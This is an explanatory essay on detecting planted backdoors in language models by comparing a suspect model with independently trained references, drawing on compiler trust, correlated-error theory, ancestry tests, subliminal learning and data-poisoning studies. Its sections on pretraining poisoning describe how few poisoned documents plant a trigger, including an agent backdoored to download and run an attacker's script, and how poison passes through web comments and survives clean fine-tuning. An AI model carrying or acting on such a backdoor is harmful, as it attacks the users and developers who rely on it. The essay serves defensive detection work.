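A compiler turns human-readable source code into machine code that computers run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden additions. One recognised the source code of the Unix login program and inserted a secret password. The other recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and readers would find nothing wrong with it, but compiling it with the altered compiler would still produce a compiler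 containing both additions.

In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a check that he called diverse double-compiling:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program has different machine code from the suspect, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect, bit by bit.

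A suspect with no planted code implements the same source code as the program from step 1, so the two must produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect's makers compiled it with a copy of itself, the output of step 2 should therefore be identical to the suspect. A match means that the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source code.

The second compiler may have bugs or even its own backdoor, as long as it contains no addition that reacts to the suspect compiler's source code. Li and colleagues require the same kind of independence from the reference model in their defence, which works as long as the same attacker has not compromised both models.

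### Retraining from a declared recipe

Wheeler's check relies on an exact match, which is possible because the same compiler always turns the same source code into the same machine code. Training is less predictable because its result depends on the random starting weights, the order of the examples and rounding differences that vary with the hardware. Two untampered runs on the same data therefore end with different weights. A developer could fix the random numbers and repeat the run on identical machines with identical software. But if that software inserted the plant, the repeat would contain it too, because the check would have lost the diversity that the second compiler provides.

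Retraining can still give statistical evidence. Suppose the developer declares the data, the training program and its settings. An examiner follows this recipe *k* times with new random numbers and measures something about each model, such as how often it writes insecure code. If the suspect came from the same recipe, it is just one more draw, and all *k* + 1 models are equally likely to have the highest rate. The chance of a rate that ranks as high as the suspect's is then

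*p = (1 + number of retrained models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (k + 1)*

If 19 retrained models all score lower than the suspect, *p* is 1/20, or 5%. The examiner has to choose a measurement that the plant affects, and choose it before looking at the results. An examiner can afford to run 19 small fine-tunes, but not to pretrain a large model 19 times.

This test can't find a behaviour planted through the declared data, because the retrained models would learn it too. Wheeler's check likewise doesn't reveal malicious code that is openly present in the source. But nobody can read all the text in a large pretraining set the way a programmer can read a compiler's source code.

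### Four kinds of independence

A reference can be separate from the suspect in four ways.

| What should be separate | Plant that both models may carry if it is not | How an examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | One in a common ancestor | Statistical tests on weights or token probabilities |
| Data | One in text that both models learned from | The developers' data records, which outsiders seldom see |
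| People and pipeline | One that an insider or a tampered training program adds | Staff and access records, or a reference from another organisation |
| Text written by other models | One that a common teacher, or the suspect itself, passes on | Records of model-written training data, and the dates of training |

One kind of independence doesn't guarantee the others. A new company may have its own weights, staff and web data, yet fine-tune on answers from a competitor's model.

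The kind of independence that matters most depends on the suspected attacker. Against an insider at the developer, for example, separate people and training software matter more than separate starting weights.

### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

New starting weights don't make two models err independently. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in 1985, for programs written by separate teams, and their argument also applies to models. Let *θ(x)* be the chance that a model errs on input *x* if someone trains it afresh by a given process. For any one input, two separate trainings are independent, so both models err with probability *θ(x)²*. The average over all inputs is

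*P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)*

Here *E* is the average over inputs, and the variance *Var(θ)* measures how much the chance of error differs between inputs. If all inputs were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the joint error rate would be the product of the two individual error rates. Some inputs are harder than others, so the joint error rate is higher than that product.

Suppose *θ* is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each model errs on 0.1 × 0.01 of all inputs, or 1 in 1,000. Both err on 0.1² × 0.01 of all inputs, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate expected if their errors were independent, which is 1 in a million. If one model errs on an input, the other has a 10% chance of erring on it too.

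Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the formula to two different processes, A and B:

*P(both err) = E[θ(A)] × E[θ(B)] + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))*

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs are hard for both processes, and it can be negative if different inputs are hard for each. If a different 1% of inputs were hard for process B, the two models in the example would never both be wrong on the same input. This is a reason to take the reference from a different process, not just from a different random start.

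### A shared plant compared with a shared mistake

A comparison misses a shared plant, just as it misses a shared mistake, because both models give the same bad answer. The formula also helps show when more references are useful. When the trigger is present, a model with the plant misbehaves almost every time and a model without it almost never does, so *θ* for these inputs is roughly the share of a process's models that carry the plant.

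When a rogue employee has altered one fine-tune, *θ* is small, and comparing it with almost any other model from the same developer would reveal the difference. If the planted behaviour comes from the training data and every training run learns it, *θ* is close to 1, and ten more models trained on those data would all behave the same way. The chance that three more models all repeat an ordinary mistake is 1 in 1,000 if *θ* is 0.1 for that mistake.

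Two models may independently make the same mistake on a hard question, but they would almost never link the same random string to the same misbehaviour by coincidence, so a shared backdoor almost certainly has a common cause. Because the attacker can choose a trigger that no benchmark contains, two models could make quite different mistakes on every public test and still share a backdoor. Studies of correlated errors measure how much variety different developers and methods produce, but they can't establish that an attacker reached only one model.

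### How often programs and models fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, without communicating, each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

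*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. It used 23 models in coding tools from five suppliers and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently.

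One mistake explains most of this. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. In each of the three languages taken alone, there were 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed. These must have been almost the same inputs each time, since there were only 429 such inputs overall.

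Using a different supplier's tool helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

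That experiment had only one task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with

*expected shared failures = failures of A × failures of B / number of tests*

If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests independently, they should share 1.2 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This matters for backdoors because a trigger is also an unusual input, although it need not be an edge case.

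Voting among three programs raised reliability from 88% to 90%, which is 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all three came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. An examiner who asks one model the same question in several ways should therefore not treat the answers as independent.

Models also agree on wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set, mostly with ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More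 accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed, so the most capable references may be among the least varied.

The study also found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

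### Correlated compared with what?

A high correlation is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single noisy forecaster.

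The measure itself produces much of that correlation, because both errors subtract the same outcome. Suppose half the questions turn out "yes", and two programs each print an independent random number between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random numbers have a variance of 1/12, so the errors correlate at

*(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75*

The three models may well share biases, but a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence that they do. Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, which may have used different questions and measures.

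Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a similar objection to studies that allow only for each model's accuracy. If two models have accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*, the usual baseline expects them to be both right or both wrong on a share of questions equal to

*p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

Suppose two models answer the same 80% of questions correctly and guess independently on the rest, with an even chance of being right. Both are 90% accurate, so the baseline predicts 82% agreement. They actually agree on 90%, although they have nothing in common except that the same questions are hard for both.

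Jo and colleagues therefore added a difficulty for each question to the baseline:

*P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢsⱼ + dᵢ)*

Here, *sⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is higher for easier questions, *aᵢ* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *Φ* converts the sum into a probability. On the data that Kim and colleagues used, this change greatly reduced the measured correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

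The result also depends on which models are used to estimate question difficulty. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they appeared nearly independent, because the formula treated every question they all missed as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the analysis included more models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

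For an examiner, the dispute is partly about terminology, because the variation in difficulty that Jo and colleagues remove is the *Var(θ)* term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Whether one calls it difficulty or similarity, comparing two models does not reveal an error that both make in the same way. The experiment with OpenAI's models also points to a practical risk. If every model in a comparison carried the same plant, inputs with the trigger would just look difficult.

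### Testing for a common ancestor

A case like text-unicorn and Palmyra calls for a test of ancestry, because similar answers can have many causes. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the same arbitrary order of hidden units that stops an examiner from subtracting unrelated models' weights. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The main test has four steps:

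1. Describe each hidden unit in a layer by its weights, or by its activity on a set of texts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the units' original order.

For the last step, let *h* be the number of units and *d* the difference in position between the two units of a pair. The rank correlation is

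*r = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (h(h² − 1))*

Suppose a layer has five units, and the best pairing matches the first three in order but swaps the last two. The sum of *d²* is 2, so *r* is 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only the original and the four that swap two neighbouring units score 0.9 or more. The *p-value*, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models have independent starting weights, is therefore 5/120, or about 4%. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest tendency to keep the original order gives a very small p-value.

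Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. These included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2.

Someone can shuffle a model's hidden units to hide its ancestry, so a second version of the test aligns the units before comparing them. This version also works across different architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its output is no longer a proven p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

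Both versions need the weights of both models. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, need only one model's training record and the other's token probabilities. A language model tends to remember text from late in its training better than text from early on, and its fine-tuned descendants retain some of this pattern. The examiner therefore takes examples from the possible ancestor's training data and computes

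*score = rank correlation between log(P(suspect) / P(reference)) and position in training*

Dividing the probability a model gives to an example by the probability an unrelated reference gives it corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. If the ancestor's developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model's probabilities can't depend on the order of that data, except by chance. Of more than 40 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models, all but six had p-values of about 1 in 100 million or less.

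| Test | What the examiner needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | Both models' weights, with the same architecture | An exact p-value |
| Aligned hidden units | Both models' weights | A score that behaves like a p-value |
| Training order, from probabilities | One model's training order and the other's token probabilities | An exact p-value |
| Training order, from text alone | One model's training order and text from the other, sometimes only a few hundred tokens | An exact or approximate p-value |

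Few developers publish their training order, so outsiders can use the last two tests mainly on fully open models. The text-only version that needs a few hundred tokens also requires the examiner to repeat the end of the ancestor's training on reshuffled data.

None of these tests shows that two models learned from separate data. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even if the models trained on identical text or one learned from the other's outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between one Pythia model and the training order of another, although both had learned from versions of the same text collection. They also report that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A poisoned collection could therefore have given both models the same planted behaviour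 without affecting any of these p-values.

A large p-value doesn't prove that the starting weights were independent either, since the test may have been too weak or someone may have disguised the model. But testing is still better than trusting labels. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) needed small Pythia models with different starting weights. They discovered that the publicly released models labelled as having different starting weights did not, and had to train their own.

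### Traits that pass through model-written text

Even a reference with separate starting weights and web data may have been trained on text that another model wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on such text can pick up the other model's traits, even when the text is unrelated to those traits. They called this *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student acquired the same preference, but the effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

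Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. When the student and teacher begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the change in the teacher's weights. This can also affect behaviour that does not appear in the outputs. The similarity in direction is not guaranteed when the starting weights differ.

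Tang and colleagues found that the trait can pass from teacher to student without shared starting weights, though usually much more weakly. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with a control trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table counts the students that preferred the target animal more than any control did. The last two columns show, for those students only, how much the animal's probability increased over the matched control.

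| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) | Largest increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
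| OLMo: same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is statistically significant. The medians leave out students that did not beat every control, so the typical effect is smaller than these medians. In the OLMo models, sharing starting weights gave no advantage when the data differed. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so ordinary training might pass on less.

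Students that learned from the teacher's token probabilities acquired the preference more consistently. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Part of the reason is that the probabilities include a score for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training objective, almost no preference passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 410 million. An examiner who trains a reference to match a suspect's probabilities should therefore not rely on a different model family to keep the planted behaviour out.

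Other experiments with number sequences found no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, in both directions. After Qwen was trained on number sequences from a cat-loving copy of itself, it named cats as its favourite animal in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0%. When the sequences came from a cat-loving OLMo, the rate was 1.2%. In the other direction, OLMo's rate went from 1.5% to 1.7%. For dogs and tigers, the rates after training across families were at most slightly above the untrained model's and often below it. There was also almost no transfer between Qwen models of different sizes.

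Blank and colleagues explain this by the way models store concepts. The teacher's preference acts like a steering vector added to its activations, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they replaced the student's activation along this direction with that of the original model, the student lost more than half of its preference. A different model stores "cat" along another direction, so training on the same numbers doesn't make it prefer cats.

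The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues normally used 10,000 number sequences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a test with a million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on them named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while Qwen students did so in 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller test with two runs per student showed the same gap. Transfer between model families therefore seems possible but weak, at least through number sequences.

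A student may also fail to acquire a trait for reasons unrelated to its ability. The Nemotron model that gained nothing from a Qwen teacher's skill at counting letters reached 80.9% accuracy when Dubiński and colleagues trained it directly on the task.

Number sequences are unusual training data for a language model, and ordinary prose may transmit more of a model's traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between model families through natural language. Developers commonly fine-tune on answers and reasoning in prose, and DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach both Qwen and Llama models. Models that learn from the same teacher may also share weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking a group of such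 models takes fewer distinct attacks than breaking a group of their parents.

None of the number-sequence experiments between families involved a backdoor. Their results for animal preferences may not apply to backdoors, because a model has to learn both a trigger and a response to acquire a backdoor, whereas a preference for cats can show in any answer about animals. Until someone tests this, training dates offer a partial safeguard. A reference whose training ended before the suspect existed can't have learned from the suspect's text, though both may have learned from the same older model.

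## What shared pretraining data hides

A reference may have learned from the same web pages as the suspect, even if it finished training before the suspect existed. If an attacker poisoned those pages, both models may have the same backdoor, and comparing them would not reveal it. This can happen even if different companies trained the models from different starting weights.

The parent model is the worst reference for this kind of plant, because it already had the backdoor before fine-tuning. A matched control doesn't help either, because it starts from the same parent.

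### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to affect a larger model, which is trained on more clean text. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

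The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. In the largest models' training data, 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000.

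A second experiment continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been spread through training.

The count of 250 is not a general constant. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and a more complex one may need more examples. The largest commercial models are also trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, about forty times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

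### From poisoned text to a working agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a backdoor from pretraining through later training. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing terminal commands. The planted behaviour was writing a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

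One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request might contain. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The results are for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

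| Parameters | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Less poison produced a much weaker backdoor. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, the success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last two are too close to rank on one run each. The backdoor seldom worked at the lowest dose, even though that dose was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that produces gibberish.

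The clean training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the base model rarely produced the command because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks.

This could mislead an examiner who uses the base model as the reference. Given a prompt with the trigger, the finished agent would misbehave and the base model mostly would not, so the examiner might blame the fine-tuning data, which were clean. Comparing the two models' weights could instead lead the examiner to miss the malicious command, because the difference comes entirely from training on clean examples and may contain little trace of it.

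### What a clean reference would show

The researchers also trained models on the same corpus without the poison and gave them the same later training. An examiner would want these models as references. They never produced the malicious command, with or without the trigger, so comparing responses to prompts that contain the company's file paths would quickly expose the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about as well on paths that weren't in the poison, so the examiner would only need realistic paths from the targeted company's machines.

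The rare string would be harder to detect even for someone who knew it. If 32 attempts produce the command at least once 10.5% of the time, a single attempt could produce it as rarely as one time in 290. An examiner who took one answer per prompt could therefore need hundreds of triggered prompts to see the command.

Generic prompts would probably not reveal the planted behaviour. On a standard set of terminal tasks, poisoned models wrote the command 0.0% of the time, after rounding. On trigger-free versions of the prompts for the rare string, they wrote it at most 0.06% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 answers would have a 45% chance of containing the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and they chose the right first word of a terminal command slightly more often than the clean model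 did.

Methods that look for faint traces in ordinary text are also unlikely to work here. Mixing ordinary text into a narrow fine-tune already weakens such traces, and 99.9% of the pretraining data here was ordinary.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides a pair of models on which examiners could try this. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the open model OLMo-2-1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments inserted into the training. One experiment planted backdoors, including one that makes the model repeat its confidential prompt when a trigger appears. The reference is the original OLMo-2-1B, which they consider equivalent to the retrained model in all relevant respects except for the experiments.

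The other nine experiments would make the search more realistic, because an examiner would have to find the backdoor among many harmless differences. They gave the model invented facts, answers to benchmark questions and synthetic mathematics problems, among other things. All ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data. The backdoor's share was about 0.11%, similar to the share in the agent study.

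### How much text developers share

Most of the overlap between training sets probably comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text left in a web page's comment section reaches a training set:

*3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of inserted comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pass the filters ≈ 0.13%*

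The researchers simulated the comments in archived pages instead of posting any. Across a whole crawl, 0.13% of documents would still be about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters they used. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used corpora. A comment archived by Common Crawl can therefore reach all three corpora if it passes their filters.

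Poisoning the pretraining data doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poisoned data, the preference rose by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but clean fine-tuning cut the increase to 2.6 points. A 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of 18.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect here, but kept more of it in the agent study. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different fine-tuning, so we can't safely extend either trend to other planted behaviours or to much larger models.

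Commercial developers reveal less about their data. Since August 2026, the European Union has enforced a rule requiring them to publish a summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both name Common Crawl. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which reports an investigation by *The Atlantic*, also lists Google, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as users of the archive.

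Two developers' data could still overlap if they avoided Common Crawl, because different crawlers can collect the same poisoned page. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own web crawlers, as does SpacexAI, according to its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5*. OpenAI also reports using synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as from unnamed third-party models, so traits of older models could reach a new one through that text.

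The summaries are too vague to show how much the data overlaps. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by an Irish research group, found that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that none lists the specific websites it crawls. According to datos.gob.es (2025), Spain's open-data portal, the official template asks developers to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A poisoned dataset could be far smaller than that. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus gets an A+, so an examiner who needs a reference with well-documented data has some choice.

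Researchers can count shared text directly when corpora are open. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found 9.19 billion Turkish tokens that appear in both FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which separate teams had filtered from Common Crawl. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens, but ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of the unique documents in the RedPajama corpus came from C4. It also found that documents from C4 made up only 0.04% of mC4-en, even though both corpora come from Common Crawl. That figure is probably so low because the same pages were formatted differently in each corpus, so a count can miss shared text.

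When the data are secret, an examiner can test the models for shared text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract fourteen books from four commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. If two models can continue a long passage almost word for word, both were very probably trained on it. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a model was not trained on the text, because safeguards may block the output and the result depends heavily on the prompts. A poisoned document that appeared once in training would also be harder to extract than a famous book copied across many websites.

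### Why adding references soon stops helping

A simple model shows how shared data limits a comparison. Suppose the suspect carries a plant. With probability *c*, the poison is in data that the suspect and all the references learned from, and all of them carry the plant. Otherwise, each reference carries it independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *n* references share the plant, so that no comparison can reveal it, is

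*P(all n references share the plant) = c + (1 − c) qⁿ*

More references shrink only the second term. The next table uses *q* = 0.1 and two invented values of *c*.

| Number of references | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.0595 |
| 3 | 0.2008 | 0.05095 |

With *c* = 0.2, going from one reference to three lowers the risk only from 0.28 to 0.2008, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.2. A single reference with *c* = 0.05 gives a risk lower than that. An examiner should therefore look for one reference with separate data before adding more with the same data. As in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a common cause keeps the joint failure rate high.

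The limit also affects how reassuring a negative result should be. Suppose the examiner gives the suspect a 1% chance of carrying a plant, and the comparison always detects a plant that at least one reference lacks. With *c* = 0.2, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.28% with one reference and 0.20% with three. Real comparisons also miss plants whose trigger never appears, so the true reduction would be smaller.

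Nobody has measured *c*, and the share of text two corpora have in common is a poor substitute for it. An attacker who wants to affect many models will choose sources that many developers use, so two corpora could share only 5% of their documents and still contain nearly all the same poison.

The model also treats exposure to poison as all or nothing, while the experiments suggest a threshold. Suppose 300 copies of a poisoned document pass one developer's filters and 100 pass a stricter developer's. The gibberish experiment suggests that only the first developer's model would acquire the backdoor, so the second developer's model would be a usable reference despite the shared source. An attacker could remove that advantage by planting ten times as many copies.

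### Filtering the reference's data

A developer could train a reference on data chosen for safety rather than quantity. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of the same page to find recent additions. The developer could also leave out every page with comments, since these are only 3.4% of the crawl. That would block attacks through comments but not others, such as buying an expired web address that a dataset still lists.

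Filters that detect poison by its content have to catch almost all of it. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into the raw data, a filter that removes 90% of them leaves 250, which was enough to plant the gibberish behaviour. To leave only 100, the filter has to catch 96%, and with 25,000 documents it has to catch 99.6%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns that its poison reads like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect.

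Another possible precaution is to have a language model rewrite the training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed unnatural strings, such as those meant to cause gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived with their meaning intact. The rewriting model would also have to be free of the planted behaviour.

A curated corpus avoids some of these problems because people choose its sources in advance. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is an 8-terabyte collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources. But an open licence doesn't limit who could have altered the text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which is openly licensed.

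### Using older text

Text written before anyone had a reason to attack language models is very unlikely to contain poison aimed at them. Researchers already train models on text with early cut-off dates, mostly to study history or to test forecasts without exposing the model to later information. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, lists several of these models. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and the 4-billion-parameter Ranke-4B has cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on more than 50 billion tokens.

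Text written after the cut-off date can slip into such a corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model with a 1930 cut-off that could name the American president of 1936, and another, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that writes "Digitized by Google". These traces come from modern copies and mistaken dates, and poisoned text could enter the same way. For web text, the date an archive saved a page is safer than the date printed on the page, which an attacker can falsify.

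Fine-tuning can also bring in recent text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the same cut-off to the examples that teach its ChronoGPT models to follow instructions. This would be difficult for a reference that must work as a coding agent, because most examples of coding agents' work are recent and language models wrote many of them.

An early cut-off also creates many harmless differences. A model trained only on data from before 1913 can't write computer code, so it can't be used to check whether a suspect's code is safe. Data up to 2015 would include terminal commands and file paths, so a model trained on it might expose the backdoor in the agent study, but the data would not cover software released since then. If an investigator suspects that an attack began on a particular date, the most useful reference is one trained on data collected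 shortly before that date, because it differs least from the suspect in other ways.

### Splitting the data

A developer can also divide a corpus into parts with no documents in common and train a separate reference on each. Suppose 2,500 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the corpus. Ten parts would contain about 250 each, so all ten references might learn the gibberish backdoor. With 25 parts, each would contain about 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The poison's share of the text would be about the same in each part as in the whole corpus, but the attack's success in those experiments depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

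Dividing the data randomly dilutes the poison, while dividing it by website confines the poison to some of the parts. Dividing by website is suitable when an attacker controls only a few sites, because most references are then trained on no poison. It fails when the poison is in comments spread over many sites, which would end up in every part. With either method, near-identical copies have to be kept in the same part for the parts to be independent.

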